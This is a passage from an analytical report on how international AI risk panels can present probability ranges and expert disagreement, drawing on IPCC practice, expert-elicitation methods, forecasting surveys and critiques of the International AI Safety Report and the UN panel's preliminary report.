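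Across the experiments that offered three possible answers, 45% of responses treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. The wording of the question made a large difference, but even when the researchers asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range. In the sixth experiment, 105 students read an explanation of both views and rated how natural, logical and appealing each was. They rated the view that links narrow ranges with certainty 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale.

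These forecasts came without probabilities. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people did consider a wide range with 90% probability more certain than a narrow range with 50% probability. They suggest publishing both a narrow and a wide range, but acknowledge that this further complicates an already complicated message.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) offers some reassurance to experts who worry that giving a range will make the public trust them less. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read only that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that the figure could be somewhat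 higher or lower.

The table combines the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference from a message without uncertainty, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Effect on readers | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

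On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered it slightly more uncertain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much. In an experiment on immigration figures, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

Numerical ranges therefore seem safer than vague hedges, though readers may sometimes overlook them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people did not see a present-day figure as any more uncertain when it came with a range. All this evidence also concerns fairly ordinary statistics, and the first unemployment range reached only about 5% either side of the estimate. People may not react as calmly to a range whose top is 4,000 times its bottom, especially if they learn that two groups of experts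 disagreed.

### Sea-level rise and the top of the range

A range can be accurate and still leave out the outcome that matters most. The IPCC's 2013 report, as Løhre and colleagues quote it, projected a "likely" sea-level rise of 26–55 cm, which left up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside that range. Someone designing a flood barrier mainly needs to know how much of that chance is above 55 cm and how much higher the sea might rise, and the term "likely" does not show either.

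For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at 63–101 cm above the 1995–2014 average. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. Reporting the 2-metre rise separately kept the likely range useful for ordinary planning and still included an outcome that couldn't be given a reliable probability. A town can plan a seafront path around the likely range, while engineers at a coastal nuclear plant check what would happen at 2 metres.

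AI panels could copy two parts of this approach by reporting a badly understood extreme separately from the better-understood range and naming the process that might cause it. This would work well for a quantity such as annual losses from cybercrime, which has a historical record and a reasonably well-supported middle range. A panel could give a likely range for the losses and then describe an attack that might push them far higher.

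This approach works less well for hazard A. Sea level will almost certainly rise, so the dispute is over how much, and physical models and measurements support the middle of the range. For a catastrophic loss of control, which either happens or doesn't, the panel has no comparable models or measurements to help it decide which probabilities belong in the middle. If the panel took discipline Y's figures as its main range and added that loss of control "cannot be ruled out", it would be treating half its members' considered estimates as a remote extreme.

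### From experts' guesses to a range of losses

Researchers led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have built models that produce ranges for AI-assisted cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), they describe nine attack scenarios. One involves gangs of about ten criminals who encrypt and steal the data of small and medium-sized companies, then demand a ransom. The calculation goes as follows:

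1. **Estimate the damage without AI.** From crime data and expert review, the team's best guesses are 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives losses of $102 million a year.
2. **Put a range on each input.** The number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40, for example, and each gang's attempts from 75 to 500. These are 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team sees a 5% chance of a value below each range and 5% above it.
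3. **Ask how AI would change the inputs.** Nine cybersecurity experts considered AI systems able to solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each input and task, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them.
4. **Turn each answer into a curve.** The team fits a probability distribution to every set of figures. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the mean of the curve is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Limits of 1 and 40 with a most likely value of 10 would give a mean of 13.5, because the high end pulls it up.
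5. **Simulate.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves and multiplies them to get a yearly loss. After many repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form the output range.

The simulation is necessary because multiplying the ends directly would exaggerate the uncertainty. With the success rate fixed at 6.4%, the low ends of the team's no-AI ranges multiply to about $1.7 million a year and the high ends to $2.4 billion. But the inputs are very unlikely to all be at their low ends, or all at their high ends, at once.

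For criminals using the best AI of October 2025, the published output range is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold spread. These figures came from five simulated experts, copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different invented backgrounds, and not from the nine humans. The humans' estimates implied much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large, and had a longer tail of very high losses. The published range may therefore be too low, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

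The range also describes average yearly losses, not how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a few enormous attacks might account for much of the harm and that people find such extremes hard to estimate. They suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

Murray and colleagues hope that publishing detailed estimates will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". The separate inputs make this possible. For example, one expert may expect AI to attract many more criminals, while another expects each attack to succeed more often. The final range hides such differences because it mixes them with each expert's own uncertainty.

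The human answers suggest that both kinds of uncertainty were present. If experts took their disagreement with colleagues into account, they should have given wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was almost as certain when far from the group as when close to it. Running the simulation separately for each expert and publishing nine output ranges would let readers see these disagreements.

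This work takes a lot of experts' time. Of 43 experts approached, nine took part, and each had to give 50 sets of estimates for this one scenario. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants worried about the shortage of people who understand both AI and the field at risk. Many wanted to know whether AI systems could replace human experts, though some objected that there was little evidence the method works.

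For some hazards, it may not be possible to give even a range. Anterola and colleagues applied a similar approach to the thresholds at which AI companies should strengthen their safeguards. They could produce illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin for a defensible number. Loss of control would be harder still to estimate, because there are no past catastrophes to base the inputs on.

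### Making a decision with a range

Suppose a government could halve the probability of hazard A for $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the probability is above 4%, because half of 4% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. Different decision rules give different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Fund the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the mean (11.6%) | Prevents $58 billion of expected damage | Yes |
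| Expected value, using the geometric mean of odds (1.5%) | Prevents $7.5 billion | No |
| Worst case, using the highest estimate (40%) | Prevents $200 billion | Yes |
| Robustness: must be worthwhile at every estimate | Prevents only $50 million at 0.01% | No |
| Smallest regret | Funding wastes at most $20 billion; refusing forgoes up to $180 billion | Yes |

To calculate expected value, the government needs a single probability, so it first has to choose a rule for pooling the experts' estimates. The worst-case rule uses only the top of the range, so the decision depends entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. Under the robustness rule, the decision depends entirely on the least worried expert's estimate, though the rule would still approve any equally effective measure that cost less than $50 million. The regret rule uses both ends of the range and compares the cost of each possible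 mistake.

Choosing between the upper and lower bounds of a probability range is partly a value judgement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that a regulator worried about an AI system driving users to self-harm could use the upper bound as a precaution, while one that wanted to avoid unnecessary rules could use the lower bound.

For hazard A, every estimate from discipline X is well above the 4% break-even point and every estimate from discipline Y is well below it. The decision depends on which discipline is closer to the truth, so even an expensive investigation of why they differ could be worth far more than it costs. A minister given only the range "0.01–40%" would not know that the estimates divide by discipline.

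## Showing the distribution of expert disagreement

A panel can show a minister the gap between the estimates behind "0.01–40%" by publishing all ten, with or without an average. Specialists have long disagreed about whether to include the average. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to running such studies, reports no consensus among scientists on when or how to combine experts' answers.

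### The case against pooling

In a 1996 essay, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, the climate researcher David Keith argued against routinely averaging experts' judgments. An equally weighted average treats a view held by six of ten experts as 60% likely to be right. Keith objected that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. That fraction can also depend on which research fields have the most funding. The problem is worst when experts have different models of how the world works. If one model implies a probability near zero and another implies 25%, the average of about 12.5% follows from neither model.

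Keith preferred to work through the decision separately for each expert to see whether disagreement changes what anyone should do. The invented panel would split five to five on funding the $20 billion programme against hazard A, loss of control, which is worth its cost only if the hazard's probability is above 4%. If a programme against hazard B, a cyberattack on infrastructure, had the same cost and benefits, eight experts would support it, one would oppose it and one would be exactly at break-even. Averaging does little harm for hazard B, because almost any member's estimate leads to the same decision.

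Morgan, who worked with Keith on several climate studies, also prefers to show the range of judgements, and objects most strongly to pooling estimates that analysts will feed into a non-linear model. Suppose one expert expects 100 criminal gangs, each with a 1% chance of shutting down a power company, and another expects 10 gangs with a 10% chance each. Both experts expect one shutdown, but averaging their inputs first gives 55 gangs with a 5.5% chance each, or about three shutdowns. Murray and colleagues avoid this error in their cybercrime model by drawing all the inputs for each simulated year from a single expert.

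One of Morgan's example charts comes from a 2007 study of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the ocean currents that carry heat towards northern Europe. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues asked 12 climate scientists how likely warming was to make the circulation collapse. Like hazard A, such a collapse has no modern precedent. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, eight scientists put the probability clearly above zero, and three of those eight put it above 40%. The chart shows each scientist's answer separately, so readers can see that some consider the danger negligible while others consider it close to an even chance.

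### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, also rejects equal weights in most cases, but would replace them with weights based on a test. Cooke's "Classical Model" works as follows:

1. The organisers write ten or more seed questions from the experts' own field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For every seed question and every real question, each expert gives a median and a 5th and 95th percentile.
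3. The organisers score each expert's statistical accuracy by checking how often the true answers to the seed questions fall where the expert's percentiles imply.
4. They also score how informative the expert is. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the best score.
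6. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the real questions.

The accuracy score comes from a standard statistical test. An expert's three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the actual shares, the mismatch is

*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

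For *N* seed questions, the score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly through bad luck. The scores for 20 seed questions would look like this, if the expert's errors are evenly divided between too high and too low:

| True answers outside the expert's 5–95% range | Accuracy score |
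|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.000001 |

The weight given to overconfident experts falls very quickly. They can't make up for this by giving narrow ranges, because experts' information scores usually differ by a factor of only a few.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses of the method in aviation safety, public health and earthquake engineering. It also supported decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies, calculating weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy and information. But the advantage came from narrower answers, which had lower statistical accuracy on the test questions than the equally weighted ones.

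This is good evidence that the method works when the seed questions resemble the real ones. Scientists on Montserrat could check their forecasts within months. An AI panel would have to test its members on something other than catastrophes and hope that the skill carries over.

The result would still be a single figure that depends heavily on the weights. The mean for hazard A is 20.7% if discipline X gets 90% of the weight, and 2.5% if discipline Y does. If hazard B stays at 6.6%, hazard A ranks first whenever discipline X has more than about 28% of the weight. A panel that uses Cooke's method therefore has as much reason as any other to publish the individual estimates too.

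### Why an averaged distribution hides the split

Some panels publish a whole averaged distribution instead of a single average. This looks more informative, but it can't show whether the experts disagree.

Three panels rate the same risk on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In panel P, every expert assigns a 50% probability to level 2 and 50% to level 5. In panel Q, half the experts are certain of level 2 and half are certain of level 5. In panel R, half the experts assign 75% to level 2 and 25% to level 5, and the other half do the reverse. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives 50% on level 2 and 50% on level 5 in every panel, so charts of the averages would be identical.

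The difference appears when the variance, a measure of spread, is separated into two parts:

Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

With *n* experts, each with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ*², and a panel mean of *μ*, this is

*σ*² = (1/*n*) Σ *σᵢ*² + (1/*n*) Σ (*μᵢ* − *μ*)²

In panel P, every expert's mean is 3.5, so the means don't vary. Levels 2 and 5 are both 1.5 away from that mean, so each expert's variance is 1.5² = 2.25. In panel Q, each expert is certain and has no variance, but the experts' means are 2 and 5, both 1.5 away from the panel's mean, so the variance between the means is 2.25.

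| Panel | Within experts | Between experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: everyone is unsure | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Q: two camps are certain | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| R: two camps lean opposite ways | 1.69 | 0.56 | 2.25 |

Panel P is a case of pure imprecision and panel Q of pure conflict. Any averaged distribution could likewise come from experts who all hold exactly that distribution, or from experts who are each certain of one level, in proportions that match it. Readers cannot tell which from the average alone.

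Each curve in the Delphi study's main severity chart is an average across experts, so it doesn't show their sharp disagreement over catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues note that the experts put substantial weight on both catastrophic harm and the middle of the scale, and take this to suggest uncertainty about how large the harm will be. But two groups of experts, each confident in a different outcome, could produce the same curve.

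Dividing the variance of the experts' individual probabilities by the total variance gives a rough estimate of the share that comes from disagreement. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the panel's mean probability.

| Event | Mean probability | Share of variance between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study: catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | About 40% |
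| Invented panel: hazard A | 11.6% | 18% |
| Invented panel: hazard B | 6.6% | 1% |

The figure for the Delphi study uses a standard deviation of about 27 points, inferred from its published interval. Anyone could calculate the figure exactly from the researchers' public data.

This share is useful for finding the risks that experts dispute most, but it can't replace a chart. The two disciplines' estimates for Hazard A don't overlap, yet the share is only 18%, because an expert who says 20% or 30% is also very unsure whether the event will happen. Variance also depends on absolute gaps, so the 50-fold difference between discipline Y's lowest and highest estimates barely affects it.

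### How far apart AI forecasters are

Four projects have asked experts about AI's long-term effects:

| Project | Participants | Median estimates | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 specialists, 89 superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100: 3% among AI specialists, 0.38% among superforecasters | By camp |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: 20% and 0.12% | By camp |
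| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI: 5% | Not by discipline |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025 | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in the second wave | Many questions, mostly on AI's progress and effects | By profession |

The outcomes differ, so figures from different rows are not directly comparable.

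The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament with experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be. So experts as well as ministers could learn something from a chart of everyone's answers.

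Writers can easily lose such a split when they cite a study. Saeri and colleagues report in their introduction that the tournament's forecasters gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century, but that figure is the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all of them specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants did not attribute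 their changes to the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers found that the groups had different expectations about:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
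- how well society will respond to the danger

The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The gap between the groups also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A display of probabilities alone would make this sceptic appear to oppose the concerned group's policies.

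It is not unusual for disagreement to remain after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted responded. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Everyone surveyed worked in AI, so the results can't show whether economists or security specialists would disagree with AI researchers.

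However, Grace and colleagues' survey includes one of the best displays. It shows each of 800 randomly selected respondents as a thin vertical bar, coloured according to the probabilities that person gave to good and bad outcomes, and sorts the bars from most optimistic to most pessimistic. A chart like this can distinguish panel P, where every bar would be half one colour and half another, from panel Q, where every bar would be a single colour.

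### Splits within professions

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), does record professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that aim to map the full range of views among experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers as that wave's experts. Over the first three waves, the institute found no systematic differences between these four professions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, which repeats a question from the first. Asking the same people again can show whether individuals are converging, which comparing two different samples can't.

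*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. Here too, differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. But the survey included only 24 policy researchers and 27 AI company employees, so it could easily have missed modest differences between groups.

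Their questions also show that similar overall forecasts can hide disagreement. Economists' overall growth forecasts were fairly close together. The researchers then asked for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. The range of plausible outcomes was much wider under rapid progress, when AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Experts who disagree about the effects of very capable AI can still give similar overall forecasts if they don't consider that scenario very likely, or if they expect other forces to offset its effects.

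Academic discipline may therefore be the wrong way to group experts on an AI panel. The invented panel splits neatly by discipline, but the real evidence points more to splits within professions and between communities with different assumptions. None of these surveys settles whether disciplines divide over catastrophic risks in particular, because the institute's panel and the economic survey mostly cover progress and ordinary economic effects, and the tournament compares specialists with generalists.

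### Track records as a tiebreaker

Short-term AI forecasts can serve as seed questions for a rough version of Cooke's test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well overall. Weighting the two groups by that record would therefore give a pooled figure close to a plain average, and it would not explain the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction risk.

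On questions about AI alone, specialists have been more accurate than superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

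A panel weighted by Todd's scores would give AI experts more weight than superforecasters, and might give company leaders more weight than either. It would then rely heavily on people with a financial interest in the answer. The scores also come from a short period of unusually fast progress, so they favor anyone who tends to predict fast progress.

A bigger difficulty is that good forecasts of AI's abilities may be little help in judging who is right about catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative short-term questions was whether the evaluator METR would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI systems before 2030. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts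 but not extreme short-range ones. In the economic survey, experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expected it to arrive at different times.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress. They are only a weak reason to prefer one camp's probability of catastrophe, because someone can correctly predict a model's test scores and still be wrong about whether people would keep control of it.

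Weighting also can't correct an error that everyone shares. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. If nobody on a panel had predicted more than 32%, no set of weights could have produced a higher average.

### Objections to showing every estimate

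A disagreement distribution depends on who took part, just as an average does. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted 2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, with separate results for four groups. Respondents assumed that machines had matched humans in most professions, and estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within another 30 years. The median was 90% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 50% among leading AI researchers. The overall median was 75%, higher than in three of the four groups, because people from those conferences made up 72 of the 170 respondents. A chart of all 170 answers would have the same imbalance, but readers could notice it if the chart gave each group its own row and showed the number of people in it.

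A distribution can also give a fringe view too much space. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 40%, a chart with one bar for each school of thought makes the panel look evenly divided. Plotting one dot per expert shows readers that the high estimate comes from one person. But readers who count the dots are making the assumption that Keith criticised, since the lone expert may know something the others don't. Whichever chart it uses, the panel has to judge whether that expert's reasons meet ordinary scientific standards.

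The adversarial collaboration's organisers deliberately recruited 11 people for each camp, so the equal camp sizes don't show how common each view is. The survey of AI authors is more useful for that. Well over a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so concern about catastrophe is clearly not a fringe view in AI research, even allowing for the low response rate.

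Dots also show experts' positions without their reasons. A minister who sees two clusters can't tell whether the experts disagree about the evidence, their values or what the question means. In comments on the adversarial collaboration, one reader who mostly shared the concerned group's estimates thought extinction might be five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. That reader's dot would move a long way if the panel changed "extinction" to "catastrophe".

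*Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews about AI risk, sorts the reasons for disagreement into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral premises. The differences over existential risk came mainly from causal claims about whether people can design complex systems to behave as intended or whether unplanned behaviour emerges. Moral values played little part. Podcast guests are a poor sample of experts, but a panel could sort its own members' explanations under the same four headings.

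### Choosing a display

The simplest display that meets most of these objections has one dot per expert, grouped by discipline:

| Probability of catastrophe | Hazard A: discipline X | Hazard A: discipline Y | Hazard B: both disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | ●●●●● | | ●● |
| 1% to under 10% | | | ●●●●●●●● |
| 0.1% to under 1% | | ●●● | |
| Under 0.1% | | ●● | |

A reader can see without statistics that the experts disagree about hazard A and broadly agree about hazard B. The panel's median for hazard A would fall in the empty row.

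Each row covers about a factor of ten. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 40%, discipline Y's five dots would overlap at the left edge. Tenfold steps separate them but, like the geometric mean of odds, treat the gap between 0.01% and 0.1% as equal to the gap between 1% and 10%. The second gap usually matters much more for spending decisions. Labels such as "1 in 10,000" may help, and the panel should include an explanation of what the steps mean.

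A short statement beside each cluster can supply the main reason for it. For hazard A, using the invented dispute about tests of current AI systems, the panel might write:

- **Discipline X (10–40%):** Tests of current systems reveal behaviour that more capable systems are likely to repeat.
- **Discipline Y (0.01–0.5%):** Tests of current systems reveal little about how future systems will behave.

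Members of each cluster should write or approve their own statement, since a chair from one discipline may misstate the other's case. This seems feasible, since participants in the adversarial collaboration could accurately describe even their opponents' arguments. The panel could also state what evidence would change each group's mind.

A chart of expert estimates needs a bar instead of a dot for any expert who can't settle on one probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert might put 5% of their belief behind a catastrophe and 70% against it, and leave 25% uncommitted. Their bar would run from 5% to 30% (5% plus the uncommitted 25%). Long overlapping bars mean the experts share much of their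 uncertainty, while short bars far apart mean they disagree.

Organisers who have run Cooke's test could shade each dot by the expert's score. If the most accurate experts were all in one cluster, readers would have some reason to favour it. If they were spread across both, readers would know that the test had not settled the matter. The shading would show the test results without pooling the experts' estimates into a single figure.

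Disagreements about AI may not follow disciplines, so a panel could also group its members by employer or by their assumptions about AI progress. But with ten experts and enough possible groupings, at least one grouping will probably split the estimates neatly by chance. It is safer to choose the groupings before seeing the estimates and to report any that show no difference. Small groups also threaten anonymity, because colleagues may recognise the only economist known to expect a catastrophe. In that case, the panel can use broader categories or ask members for permission to publish the breakdown.

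All this would take a lot of space in a report on 24 risks. A panel could publish every estimate in an annex and reserve the full display for risks where its members' estimates would lead to different decisions. In the invented panel's summary, hazard B could have one line, "about 6%, with estimates from 3% to 12%", leaving space for hazard A's two clusters and the reasons behind them.

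## How international AI assessments state uncertainty today

The two main international assessments of AI often mention that experts disagree, but almost entirely in ordinary words. Neither summary rates the evidence or agreement behind its findings or gives probability ranges for its terms.

### The International AI Safety Report

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues include no table of uncertainty terms in the executive summary or introduction, and the list of contents has no entry for one. They use "likely" for quite different claims:

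- AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks.
- The share of people using AI is likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
- Risk management will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents.

The claim about automation is a forecast, while the one about AI use estimates a present-day figure. The claim about incidents is close to certain, since such incidents already happen. The IPCC's "likely" (66–100%) would technically cover all three, but the IPCC could have called the claim about incidents "virtually certain".

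The word "plausible" is even vaguer, because it could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. To make these possibilities more concrete, they include four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute. A ministry can test a policy against each scenario, but it can't tell from the scenarios alone which one deserves the most preparation.

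The wording of disputed findings varies. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new work to offset losses, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Readers can tell that economists disagree, but not how many hold each view or how large a loss the pessimists expect. On cyberattacks, the summary describes it as "uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. That could mean that every expert is unsure, or that experts are confident but disagree.

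In a passage of the report quoted by Computer Weekly, Bengio and colleagues attribute some of the uncertainty to unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions and varied institutional responses. Experts who agree about the technology could still disagree about how institutions will respond, so it could be useful to ask a divided panel about each of these sources.

Disagreement among the contributors is harder to find. The introduction says they "differ on some points" but doesn't list them. A disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the report.

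The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set rules for the first report in the series. Writers had to state clearly where experts agreed, and acknowledge where and why the wider expert community did not. If the advisory panel of national nominees could not reach consensus, the chair decided what the report would say, and panel members could have their dissent noted in footnotes or an appendix. The UK's page for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirms that the first full edition followed these rules. Bengio and colleagues don't mention the option of noting dissent in their 2026 account of the review process, in which the writing team incorporates feedback "where appropriate".

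Even under the original rules, only the national nominees had this option. If an economist and a machine learning researcher on the writing team had disagreed about a finding, neither would have been entitled to record the disagreement in a footnote. A panel that wants to show splits between disciplines would have to extend the option to the people who do the analysis.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

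In August 2025, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up a separate panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The panel describes its mandate as scientific rather than political. It has to document the evidence, the consensus and disagreements among scientists, and the most urgent gaps in knowledge.

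In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the text a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is probably a slip for "unanimous"). *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, contains a very similar disclaimer.

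Because the disclaimer covers the whole report, it doesn't show which findings members reject. If each of the 40 members rejected a different finding, every finding would have at least 39 supporters. If 15 members rejected the same finding about loss of control, that finding would have only 25. The disclaimer would be accurate in both cases, but a minister would want to know which was true.

The panel also does not define any of its uncertainty terms, such as "may", "could" and "likely", though it does define "balanced" as evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. Its warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is therefore compatible with almost any probability above zero.

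Near the end of the report, the panel lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

| Area | What is missing or in dispute |
|---|---|
| Productivity across the economy | Forecasts rest on different assumptions about adoption and new tasks |
| Labour markets | Economies can create new work, but it may not be widespread or of good quality |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | Researchers poorly understand the extent of the risk |
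| Environment | No standard measurements cover AI's full life cycle |
| Global supply chain | Its full effects need more investigation |
| Laws and other governance measures | Evidence that they work in practice is thin |
| Effects on individuals and society | Studies capture snapshots, not cumulative effects |

This list is more useful than the disclaimer because it shows which subjects are uncertain and why. Productivity forecasters disagree partly because they start from different assumptions, so a minister could ask them to defend those assumptions. For the environment, the main need is better measurement.

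The list doesn't include loss of control. The panel calls the listed areas examples, so it isn't claiming to be confident about everything else, but a reader who took the list as complete could easily think the panel was making that claim.

The panel's account of economic forecasts shows disagreement most clearly. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at under 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates put gross domestic product 5–7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. These forecasts are very far apart, though they measure different things and the last depends on an extreme assumption.

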